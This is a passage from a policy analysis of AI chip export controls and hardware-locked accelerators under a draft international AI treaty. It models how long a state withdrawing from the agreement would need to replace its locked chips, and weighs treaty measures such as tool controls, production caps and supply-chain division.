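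| Foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

The Chinese share therefore rises from 66 to 79 per cent. Chinese production did grow, but the share could have risen that far without any growth. If a country buys 66 home-made chips and 34 foreign ones, then later buys the same 66 home-made chips but only 17 foreign ones, the domestic share rises from 66 to 80 per cent, even though the country is getting fewer chips.

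Huawei's share of the Chinese market also doesn't show how much computing power China is adding compared with the rest of the world. The average Ascend chip made in 2026 has the computing power of about 0.6 H100s, and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9. Even if Huawei supplied every AI chip in China, the country would add less than 4 per cent as much computing power a year as Nvidia sells worldwide.

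Individual data centres show the difference. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's comparison of 6 November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Electricity explains only part of the gap. Horinger has 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, about 18 per cent of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in September, so it gets less than half as much computing power from each megawatt.

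Even the Horinger site probably depends on foreign parts, since Epoch AI thinks it uses 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the site to grow from 104,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 141,000 in early 2028. That is an increase of about 36 per cent in 14 months, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year.

### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall by renting chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 1 million rented abroad. The South China Morning Post reported these figures, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) repeated them in October. The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million rented. Renting would account for more than two-fifths of that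 growth, and US-designed chips would make up about 65 per cent of the total.

Nobody knows precisely how much computing power China rents. By the institute's figures, renting adds 28 per cent to the computing power China has at home. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting could be adding more than 60 per cent even if Chinese customers rent only a modest share of American cloud capacity.

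A single deal can be large by Chinese standards. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At 16-bit precision, those chips have about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s, or roughly two-fifths of Horinger's. Many Chinese customers in South-East Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years. These arrangements were legal at the time.

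The US government moved to restrict them on 15 November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced a rule on remote access. It took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with "significant" computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

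The institute's forecast predates this rule, so China may never reach 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents. American officials cannot switch off a data centre in Malaysia, but its owner may drop its Chinese customers to keep buying new chips. In early December it was still unclear how many owners would do so.

### Have the controls sped up substitution?

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) names Jensen Huang of Nvidia as a leading advocate of the view that the controls have made China self-sufficient sooner. He argues that tighter controls speed up China's progress and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips.

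There is plenty of evidence that substitution has accelerated. Huawei's unit output has nearly doubled in a year, and CXMT is increasing its HBM capacity sixfold in 2026. ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to early 2027. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. The shortage also gives Chinese developers a reason to find and fix faults in Huawei's software.

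It is harder to show that the controls caused all of this. China's government already wanted its own chip industry, and MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* describes chipmaking as a field that the government considers fundamental and in which China lags behind the United States. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of American chips that Washington would have allowed. Demand for AI chips has risen everywhere since 2022, so Chinese production would probably have grown without any controls, though perhaps more slowly.

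The opposing view is that the controls have kept China's supply far below what it could have imported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so those chips would equal 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

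A break-even calculation supports the same conclusion. The assumption most favourable to the first view is that Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls. In that case, the controls would have given China an extra 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, when Nvidia is expected to ship 23 million. If the chips that the controls stopped China from buying amount to more than about 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, the controls reduced China's computing power overall. China's share would very likely have been larger than that, since it has the world's second-largest economy and several of the leading AI companies.

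The controls are only one reason for the gap. Chan testified to Congress that Chinese AI companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without controls, China would have bought more chips, but probably not as many as the United States.

The two views are compatible because they concern different quantities. Controls can make domestic production grow faster and still leave the country with less computing power for years. Rhodium Group's scenarios help to show how long that might last. They estimate how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms, under looser and tighter controls:

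| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese growth | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent from large US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group treats the growth of Chinese production as uncertain and does not assume that tighter controls increase it. If strict enforcement did turn weak growth into strong growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under looser controls with weak growth. In these scenarios, even a very strong substitution effect would only bring China back by 2030 to where it would have been under looser controls, after several years with much less computing power. It might do better than that later, because its chip industry would be larger.

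CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can slow and disrupt China's efforts but cannot stop them. That fits the evidence so far. In four years of determined effort, China has replaced a small part of what it could have bought, and its production is now growing quickly from that low base.

### How well China's case fits a state that withdraws

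China has had several advantages that a departing state might lack. The most important is that the chips it already owned kept working, so its companies could go on training models and earning money while Huawei and SMIC improved. Under a hardware lock, most of the chips a departing state already owned would stop working within months.

China also started with one of the world's largest chip industries. SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and the assembly firms had factories, trained staff and customers before October 2022. Few other countries have a comparable industry, so most would take much longer than China to reach the same output.

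China also never faced a complete embargo. The United States tightened its controls in stages, which gave Chinese firms time to buy tools and memory before each new restriction, and many tools remained on sale afterwards. Restricted chips also kept arriving. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips ended up in China, nearly nine times the power capacity of Horinger. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some of the routes through universities, South-East Asian intermediaries and an importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips. In January 2026, the United States also began considering licences for H200 sales to China.

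In some respects, though, a departing state could move faster than China has. Chinese companies could often get Nvidia chips and preferred them, which reduced demand for domestic ones. A state whose chips had all stopped would have to accept whatever its own fabs could make. It would also have empty data centres with power and cooling already in place, whereas a new building at Horinger takes about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation.

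If China left an agreement in the 2030s, its record since 2022 could understate how well it would make AI chips without foreign tools, because it would start with production lines and engineers that it did not have when the controls began. The United States has Nvidia, the memory maker Micron, several leading toolmakers and TSMC's fabs in Arizona, but if it left, it would still need EUV machines and parts from the Netherlands.

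## Calculating how long the exit cost lasts

A simple model combines the ageing of a state's locked chips with the time the state needs to replace them. In the examples below, a state that starts making its own accelerators within three years replaces its locked fleet after four to six years, while one that needs eight years to start takes eight to eleven. The model is an original illustration, not a published forecast, and its inputs are round numbers chosen to show which of them matter most.

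### The model

The model has five inputs:

- *K* is the number of locked chips on the day the state leaves, in H100-equivalents.
- δ is the depreciation rate of those chips.
- *L* is the lead time in years, from the exit to the first home-made accelerators.
- *r* is the length of the ramp in years.
- *Q* is the number of H100-equivalents the state makes each year once the ramp is over.

If the locks had never engaged, the locked chips would have delivered this much after *t* years:

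locked chips = *K* · e^(−δ*t*)

The state makes nothing for the first *L* years. Its output then climbs in a straight line from zero to *Q* over *r* years, and stays there. Adding up everything made so far gives the home-made stock:

during the ramp: home-made chips = *Q* · (*t* − *L*)² / (2*r*)

after the ramp: home-made chips = *Q* · (*t* − *L* − *r*/2)

The square appears because both the time spent producing and the rate of production grow during the ramp. Over a full ramp, the state makes half of what it would have made at full output, so the second formula subtracts *r*/2.

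The replacement time, *T*, is the moment when the two stocks are equal. Only the ratio of *K* to *Q* affects it, so a state with ten times as many locked chips and ten times the output would take just as long to replace them.

The economic model *GATE* uses a fuller version of this calculation. Its stock of computing hardware also grows with each year's investment and shrinks at a constant depreciation rate, but investment and hardware progress depend on the rest of the economy. This section fixes both in advance, so the arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

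### The base case

Suppose the state has 1 million locked H100-equivalents, close to the roughly 1.2 million that China had made or legally acquired by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures on smuggling. The lead time is three years and the ramp takes two, both about normal for an experienced chipmaker that can buy any tool it wants. Full output is 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, a little under half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The example also assumes that home-made chips do not age.

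The table shows both stocks over time at the low, middle and high depreciation rates, which correspond to physical failures, market rents and speed relative to the newest chips.

| Years after exit | Locked chips, δ = 0.01 | Locked chips, δ = 0.2 | Locked chips, δ = 0.5 | Home-made chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 990,000 | 819,000 | 607,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 980,000 | 670,000 | 368,000 | 0 |
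| 3 | 970,000 | 549,000 | 223,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 961,000 | 449,000 | 135,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 951,000 | 368,000 | 82,000 | 400,000 |
| 6 | 942,000 | 301,000 | 50,000 | 800,000 |
| 7 | 932,000 | 247,000 | 30,000 | 1,200,000 |

At the middle rate, the state's new chips make up for the locked ones after 4.9 years. By then the state has made 373,000 chips, and the locked chips would have been worth the same number of new ones. Ageing has therefore closed more of the gap than manufacturing, since it has reduced what the locked chips would have been worth from the original million new chips by 627,000.

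At the low rate, the locked chips hardly decline, so the state has to build nearly all of the million chips itself, which takes 6.3 years. At the high rate, it has to build only about 127,000, which takes 4.1 years.

### Why lead time matters more than ageing

Changing the lead time gives these replacement times, in years:

| Lead time | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
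| 5 years | 8.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 8 years | 11.2 | 9.3 | 8.4 |

Raising the depreciation rate fiftyfold, the full range in the table, shortens the wait by only two to three years. Increasing the lead time from three years to eight lengthens it by four to five years. At the middle depreciation rate, each extra year of lead time adds about ten months, while raising δ from 0.2 to 0.3 removes only four months.

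Ageing cannot bring the replacement time below the lead time, however fast the old chips lose value. A state with no working accelerators cannot make replacements until its first fab starts production. Ageing affects only how many chips the fab must then make, and a fab at full output makes them quickly.

The same limit applies to extra output. If the state doubled its full output to 800,000 a year, the replacement time at the middle rate would fall from 4.9 to 4.4 years. Halving output would raise it to 5.6 years. Shortening the ramp from two years to one would save about five months, and lengthening it to four would add nearly eight. Speeding up replacement this way is also expensive. *GATE* assumes that supply-chain bottlenecks make the cost of adding computing hardware rise more than quadratically with the rate of investment.

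This makes the lead time the most important number to estimate, and it is also the least certain. There are good data on how often chips fail and how fast their rental prices fall, but nobody has observed a state building an accelerator industry under a complete embargo. Any error in the estimated lead time changes the calculated duration of the exit cost by almost the same amount.

### How much computing the state loses

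The replacement time doesn't measure how large the loss is. The total loss is the gap between the two stocks, added up from the exit until they cross. It is measured in chip-years, where one chip-year is the work one H100-equivalent does in a year. At the middle rate with a three-year lead time, the locked chips would have delivered 3.1 million chip-years by the crossing point, and the home-made ones deliver 0.2 million. The loss is 2.9 million chip-years, more than three-quarters of it in the three years before the first home-made chip.

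Renting 2.9 million chip-years of continuous use would cost about $60 billion at $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year H100 contract in March 2026. A state under embargo could not rent the chips at any price, so for such a state this figure is a lower bound.

Here ageing matters more than lead time:

| Lead time | Loss at δ = 0.01 | Loss at δ = 0.2 | Loss at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.0 million | 2.9 million | 1.7 million |
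| 5 years | 6.8 million | 3.5 million | 1.9 million |
| 8 years | 9.6 million | 4.1 million | 2.0 million |

Even if the state never made another chip, its loss could not exceed *K*/δ. At the high depreciation rate, this limit is 2 million chip-years, and the state loses 1.7 million even with the shortest lead time in the table. A longer wait adds little because the chips would soon have been worth almost nothing. At the low rate, that longer wait nearly doubles the loss. A government concerned about the length of the gap should therefore examine its fabs first, but if its concern is the total loss, it should first decide which depreciation rate applies.

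Better software would increase the loss but not how long it lasts. It raises the output of every chip, old or new, so it multiplies both sides of the equation and cancels out.

### When home-made chips age too

The base case assumes that the locked chips age but the home-made ones do not. If home-made chips also lose output to breakdowns at the same rate, starting from the day each one is switched on, the replacement times rise only slightly, from 6.3, 4.9 and 4.1 years to 6.4, 5.0 and 4.2. The change is small because most home-made chips are less than two years old when their total output matches what remains of the locked chips' output, so few have had time to wear out.

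Obsolescence is a more serious problem for the model. At the high rate, an H100 that has sat idle for five years is worth about 8 per cent of a frontier chip. But a new, domestically made chip that is only as fast as an H100 is also worth about 8 per cent. Discounting only the idle H100 makes replacement look easier than it is.

If the discount applies to both, it cancels out, and the state has to make a full million H100-equivalents however fast the frontier moves. Ignoring breakdowns, this takes 6.5 years with a three-year lead time, 8.5 years with a five-year lead time and 11.5 years with an eight-year lead time. These times are close to the low-rate results, so those results are the best guide for a state whose fabs make copies of an older chip.

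The shorter times would hold only if the home-made chips improved as fast as the world's best. In year five, an output worth 400,000 new chips would have to equal 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year at the middle rate and 4.9 million at the high rate. A state making its first accelerators could hardly manage that. A state with an established chip designer might come closer, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, which would require them to improve about as fast as Nvidia's.

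Turyshev's design for an orbital data centre supports the same conclusion. Each year, for each megawatt of computing equipment, it includes 323 to 349 planned upgrades and only about 70 repairs or replacements of failed and worn-out parts. Most of the turnover is therefore optional upgrading, which a state without suppliers could not do.

### If the fleet would have grown

The calculations so far measure the exit cost against the fleet the state owned on the day it left. A finance ministry would more likely measure it against the computing power the state would have had if it had stayed. Suppose the agreement allowed growth and the fleet would have expanded by a cautious 50 per cent a year.

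| Years after exit | Fleet if the state had stayed | Home-made chips | Home-made share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3.4 million | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 5.1 million | 0.1 million | 2% |
| 5 | 7.6 million | 0.4 million | 5% |
| 6 | 11.4 million | 0.8 million | 7% |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 1.6 million | 6% |
| 10 | 57.7 million | 2.4 million | 4% |

In the base case at the middle rate, the locked chips count as replaced by year five. The state then has 400,000 H100-equivalents instead of the 7.6 million it would otherwise have had, so its shortfall has grown from 1 million to 7.2 million. Home-made chips as a share of that larger fleet peak at about 7 per cent in the seventh year, then decline because annual output is constant while the larger fleet keeps compounding. If that fleet grew at the world's recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, home-made chips would amount to 0.3 per cent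 of it by year five.

With a steady output of 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, the state catches up only if its fleet would have grown by less than about 10 per cent a year had it stayed. If the state instead doubled its output every year after the ramp, it would overtake a fleet growing at 50 per cent a year about 14 years after leaving. By then it would need to make about 200 million a year, so the calculation mainly shows how far behind it would have fallen.

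Most of this shortfall comes from missed purchases, not the locks. It also depends heavily on how strict the agreement is. If the treaty capped every member's computing power, the state would have stayed at 1 million H100-equivalents, replacing chips as they failed, and its own fabs would reach that level after 6.5 years. The cost of leaving a strict agreement is therefore shorter-lived, because the members who stay do not get further ahead in hardware.

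### If the state wants only a fixed level of AI

A third measure gives the opposite result. A government might only want its hospitals, tax offices and army to keep AI as capable as they had on the day of the exit, even if other countries have something better. The cost of a fixed level of capability has been falling very quickly, so the government would need fewer chips each year to provide it.

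*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

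The price of an answer is the chip time it takes multiplied by what the seller charges for that time, so several things can lower the price without reducing the chip time. Falling prices alone therefore don't show that the state needs only a thirteenth as many chips after a year. Suppose a company uses ten seconds of one chip to answer a question and charges ten cents. If a competitor appears and the company cuts its price to five cents, the answer still takes ten seconds of the same chip.

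Prices also fall because new chips do more work per dollar, but this does not help a state that cannot buy them. The state can still use better software, such as smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones. Only the part of the price fall that comes from software reduces the number of chips it needs.

The way prices fall over time suggests that sellers' margins play a large part in the decline. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition brings the price down.

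*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate the causes by using only openly available models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. This leaves a gain in software efficiency of around threefold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The same post quotes an Epoch AI finding that the computation needed to train a model to a set level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. It also quotes a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

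Epoch AI's numbers allow a rough check. Performance per dollar of AI hardware has improved by about 49 per cent a year. Dividing the later 4.7-fold price fall by 1.49 gives about 3.2, close to the other estimates. The match may be partly luck, because results vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

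With a threefold gain each year, a service that used all 1 million H100-equivalents on the day of the exit would need 333,000 after one year, 111,000 after two and 37,000 after three. The first home-made chips could then take over within six months, so the replacement time would be 3.5 years. The accumulated loss would be about 0.9 million chip-years, less than a third of the base-case figure. Using the 13-fold price fall by mistake would have given 3.1 years and 0.4 million chip-years, so the error affects the size of the loss much more than how long it lasts.

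The state might not have to wait for a fab if some of its chips had no lock. If 30 per cent of the fleet were unlocked, those chips alone could provide the original level of service after 1.1 years, or after 2.1 years if only 10 per cent were unlocked.

All of this assumes that the departing state can get the better software. It could download openly released models but not those that companies keep to themselves, and its own researchers would have few chips for experiments. An agreement that slowed AI research everywhere would also slow the savings in chips. Reaching a fixed level of capability is also a modest aim, because rivals can use better software too. If the software let the departing state do the same work with a third of the chips, a rival with a full fleet could use it to do three times as much work.

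### Three kinds of state

A lead time of three years is too short for some countries and too long for others. The next table uses the same 1 million locked H100-equivalents for three countries with different starting points, all cut off from foreign tools and chips. The inputs are judgements, and those for the first country are little more than guesses.

| | No chip industry | Older fabs only | Near-frontier fabs already running |
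|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 15 years | 8 years | 1 year |
| Ramp | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Full output a year | 100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Replacement time, δ = 0.01 | 24.8 years | 13.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Replacement time, δ = 0.2 | 16.7 years | 10.0 years | 3.1 years |
| Loss in chip-years, δ = 0.01 | 18.9 million | 11.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Loss in chip-years, δ = 0.2 | 4.8 million | 4.2 million | 1.9 million |

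A country with no chip industry, such as a rich state that has imported all its accelerators, would have to create toolmakers and train engineers before it could design a production line. ASML, with suppliers in many countries, needed 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype to commercial chips. For such a state, the exit cost is permanent for most practical purposes. At the middle rate, the model gives a crossing point after 16.7 years, but only because the locked chips would by then be worth no more than 36,000 new ones.

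A country whose fabs make older kinds of chips has sites, cleanrooms and trained staff, but it lacks a process fine enough for accelerators and lacks many of the tools to run one. TSMC allows five to seven years to develop and ramp up a new process with every tool available, so eight years to first production is fairly optimistic for a country that must make or copy some of the tools. The country's replacement time would be 10 to 14 years, which is longer than most governments last.

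The third country already makes accelerators, or makes phone chips on a process good enough for accelerators, so it doesn't need to build a new fab. The table allows a year for its engineers to produce designs without locks, switch production lines to them and wait for the first wafers. It then assumes an output of 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, which matches what Huawei could make in 2026 without foreign memory. This country would replace its locked chips in three to four years.

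A shortage of memory could delay the state for much longer. Only about 120,000 of Huawei's 500,000 chips would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If the state's data centres could not use chips with slower memory, its output would fall to 120,000 a year, and its replacement time would rise to 5.0 years at the middle rate and 9.6 years at the low rate.

Wafers would be less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or finer in 2026, most of which do not go into Huawei's AI chips. At the yields estimated for those chips, a quarter of that capacity could produce more than 2 million H100-equivalents a year, if memory and packaging could keep up. At 2 million a year, the near-frontier state would replace its locked chips in 2.1 years at the middle rate. Quadrupling production would save one year, and the lead time and ramp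 would account for nearly all of the remaining 2.1 years.

Even this state would fall far behind a fleet growing by 50 per cent a year. With an output of 500,000 chips, its home-made chips would peak between four and five years after it left, at about a fifth of what it would have had inside the agreement.

Countries can also move from one column to another in the years it takes to develop and install the locks. Ansari observes that chipmaking is starting to spread beyond the few countries that now dominate it. If a country with older fabs reached the near-frontier column during those years, its replacement time at the middle rate would drop from 10.0 years to 3.1. Estimates of the exit cost based on today's chip industry may therefore be too high by the time locks are widespread.

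### Partial locking and electricity

The model assumes that every chip the state owns has a lock. If only 56 per cent of its capacity were locked, as after two years of 50 per cent annual growth, the replacement time in the base case at the middle rate would fall only from 4.9 years to 4.5, because the state would still wait three years for its first chip. The accumulated loss would fall by almost half, from 2.9 million chip-years to 1.5 million.

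Under a cap on computing power, only 6 per cent of the fleet might be under lock after three years. The replacement time would still be 3.5 years, but the total loss would be about 150,000 chip-years, which would barely affect a large country. The replacement time is therefore of little use for judging an agreement unless the locked share is also known. The exit cost ends earlier if the locks stop holding, since the state can then restart its old chips without waiting for new ones.

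Electricity is another possible limit, because home-made chips tend to need more of it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts when they amounted to 15 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, shutting down 1 million locked H100-equivalents would free about 0.7 gigawatts, along with their buildings and cooling.

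Huawei's data centre at Horinger gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt as the largest American site. If the state's own chips needed twice as much power as the locked ones for the same work, the freed supply could run 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 373,000 the state needs at the middle rate. At the low rate it needs 939,000, so it would have to add roughly 0.6 gigawatts of supply, three to four times what Horinger's computing equipment uses. The state would have over six years to build this, and a new building at Horinger takes about two years, so the extra demand would add more to the cost of replacement than to the time it takes.

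The ratio could be worse. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. If home-made chips needed four times the power for the same work, the freed power supply would run only 250,000 H100-equivalents, and the state would reach that limit about four and a half years after leaving. To replace the whole fleet at the low rate, the state would need another 1.8 gigawatts, nearly twice the power of Colossus 2, and would have to start building that supply well before its fabs reached full output.

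## What members can do to shorten or lengthen the replacement time

The calculations so far assume that a state starts replacing its locked chips on the day it withdraws. A government that plans to leave can start years earlier, while those chips still run and foreign suppliers still sell to it. In the base case, a state that began building its fab three years before leaving would replace its locked chips about two and a half years after leaving, instead of almost five. The other members can lengthen the wait by controlling chipmaking tools, capping output or dividing the supply chain between them. However, the measures that add the most time also require members to give up the most independence.

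### Preparing to leave while still a member

A state saves the most time by starting its fab before leaving the agreement. If the fab takes three years to reach first production and the state starts it three years before leaving, no lead time remains when it leaves. The table applies this to the base case, with 1 million locked H100-equivalents, a two-year ramp and a full output of 400,000 a year.

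| Fab begun | Lead time left at exit | Replacement time, δ = 0.01 | Replacement time, δ = 0.2 | Loss in chip-years, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of exit | 3 years | 6.3 years | 4.9 years | 2.9 million |
| 1 year before | 2 years | 5.4 years | 4.1 years | 2.5 million |
| 3 years before | None | 3.4 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 million |
| 5 years before | None, and the ramp is over | 2.4 years | 1.8 years | 0.9 million |

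At the middle rate, the three-year head start saves only 2.4 years, because the locked chips have lost less of their value by the time the new ones arrive. The table leaves out the few months a fab needs to switch to an unlocked design. A state could prepare that design in advance, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice, since the work needs engineers and computers but no factory.

A member could openly build a fab to make locked accelerators or phone processors, then convert it after leaving the agreement. Other members would find it hard to tell an ordinary industrial policy from a plan to withdraw.

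A state could also keep older, unlocked chips in storage. With 300,000 H100-equivalents in reserve, the base-case state would still need 4.7 years to replace its locked chips, but its loss would fall from 2.9 million chip-years to 2.0 million. The reserve helps most in the first years, when the state has no other usable chips.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make such a reserve hard to hide. Each member would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days after that. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a member could not write off good chips as scrap. Members may keep smaller sets outside the declared sites, but hiding 300,000 H100-equivalents in sets of 16 would take 18,750 separate places.

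Stockpiling tools matters most to a state that has only older fabs. In the earlier example, such a state had a lead time of eight years when cut off from foreign suppliers, and a replacement time of 10.0 years at the middle rate. If it imported the tools and developed the process while still a member, and had only three years of work left when it exited, it would replace its locked chips in 6.0 years. China did something similar on a smaller scale when it bought foreign tools and memory before each round of export controls.

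Memory is easier to stockpile than tools because it takes up little space and needs no installation. A state would need 4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to replace 1 million locked chips, assuming four stacks per H100-equivalent as in the earlier B200 example. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, so a determined government could probably store enough within a year.

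### Controlling the sale of chipmaking tools

Under Article VI of the draft, sales of AI chips between members are presumed approved, but each sale of equipment for making AI chips needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, the agreement's governing body. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an equipment sale. The Council would have to weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

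Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. They would be especially concerned about a country that "became a Party, built up an AI chip supply chain, and then withdrew". The same rule would help an agreement that relied on hardware locks. The draft does not require such locks, although Article VII lists remote deactivation among the methods inspectors may use.

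For a state without advanced fabs, the rule could stop the lead time from falling from eight or fifteen years to three. It would have much less effect on a state whose fabs already make accelerators or good phone chips, since that state could replace its locked chips in three to four years without buying new machines. The rule therefore protects the agreement least against the countries with the largest AI industries.

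The rule has a gap even for newcomers, because another paragraph of Article VI leaves equipment for other advanced chips unrestricted between members, and a lithography machine that prints phone processors can also print accelerators. Unless the treaty's annex listed machines by what they can do, a member could freely equip a phone-chip fab and convert it after leaving. In the earlier examples, having such a fab shortens the replacement time from 10.0 years to 3.1. Closing the gap would give the Council power over much of the ordinary electronics industry.

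The draft may leave a similar gap for high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would monitor its production, but the draft restricts sales between members only for AI chips and the equipment to make them. Unless the annex added memory to the list, a member could stockpile it without breaking any rule.

Importing tools in secret would be difficult, because they are bulky and come from very few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using customs records to spot unexplained surges in shipments. These records would not reveal machines that a state built for itself.

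The draft covers domestically made tools by applying to sales within a country as well. A Chinese toolmaker would need American consent to supply a Chinese AI chip fab, and an American toolmaker would need Chinese consent to supply an American one. Both governments would probably see this as a serious loss of sovereignty. A company that built machines for its own fabs might also argue that it had not sold or transferred anything.

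Article VIII goes further and restricts research into better ways of making AI chips. If members obeyed it, a country with older fabs could not use its years in the agreement to develop a finer process, and would still have all that work to do when it left. But research is easier to hide than a factory. The public did not learn of China's prototype EUV machine until months after its builders had finished it.

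### Capping chip production

Article VI also lets the Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but not to build up stocks that would help a state after it withdrew.

If stockpiled chips had hardware locks too, they would be useless to a departing state. A cap would then matter mainly because it gave members less reason to build large fabs. A fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents with six-year lives needs about 167,000 replacements a year. If a state's fabs could make only that many, replacing the locked fleet would take 3.2 years at the middle rate and 5.7 at the low rate, even if the fabs ran at full output from the first day. With a capacity of 400,000 a year, it would take 1.8 years at the middle rate and 2.4 at the low rate.

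However, the draft would limit production, not capacity. A state with a capacity of 400,000 could comply by using 42 per cent of it for accelerators and leaving the rest idle or using it for phone chips. After leaving the agreement, it could return to full accelerator output within months. To lengthen the replacement time reliably, members would also have to limit the number of machines.

Inspectors could check such a limit fairly easily. Wasil and colleagues note that a fab's floor area and its number of lithography machines cap how many chips it can make. Checking actual output would require more access, because output depends on die sizes and yields, which chipmakers prefer to keep secret.

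The main reason to refuse a cap is that it would restrict supply when TSMC already cannot meet demand for AI chips. Members would also have to agree on how many chips each may make, and countries with small shares would depend on the others for replacements. Since the Council acts only by consensus, a disagreement between the United States and China would leave production uncapped.

A complete ban would be simpler to check. The notes to the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website consider one in case members cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling, though this would mean losing the useful work that new chips could have done. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a similar moratorium and think rival states could easily verify it for themselves, for example by monitoring a fab's electricity use.

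The effect on replacement time would depend on what happened to the closed fabs. A state that kept its machines working might restart production within a year, while one that had dismantled them would have to start over. A ban would also prevent members from introducing locks in new chips, so they would have to retrofit existing ones.

### Dividing the supply chain

Aarne and Petrie's idea of spreading the supply chain would add time even for the most advanced chipmakers. If no bloc could make accelerators alone, a departing state would have to create whatever stages it lacked. It could work on several at once, so the slowest would set the lead time:

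lead time = max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ)

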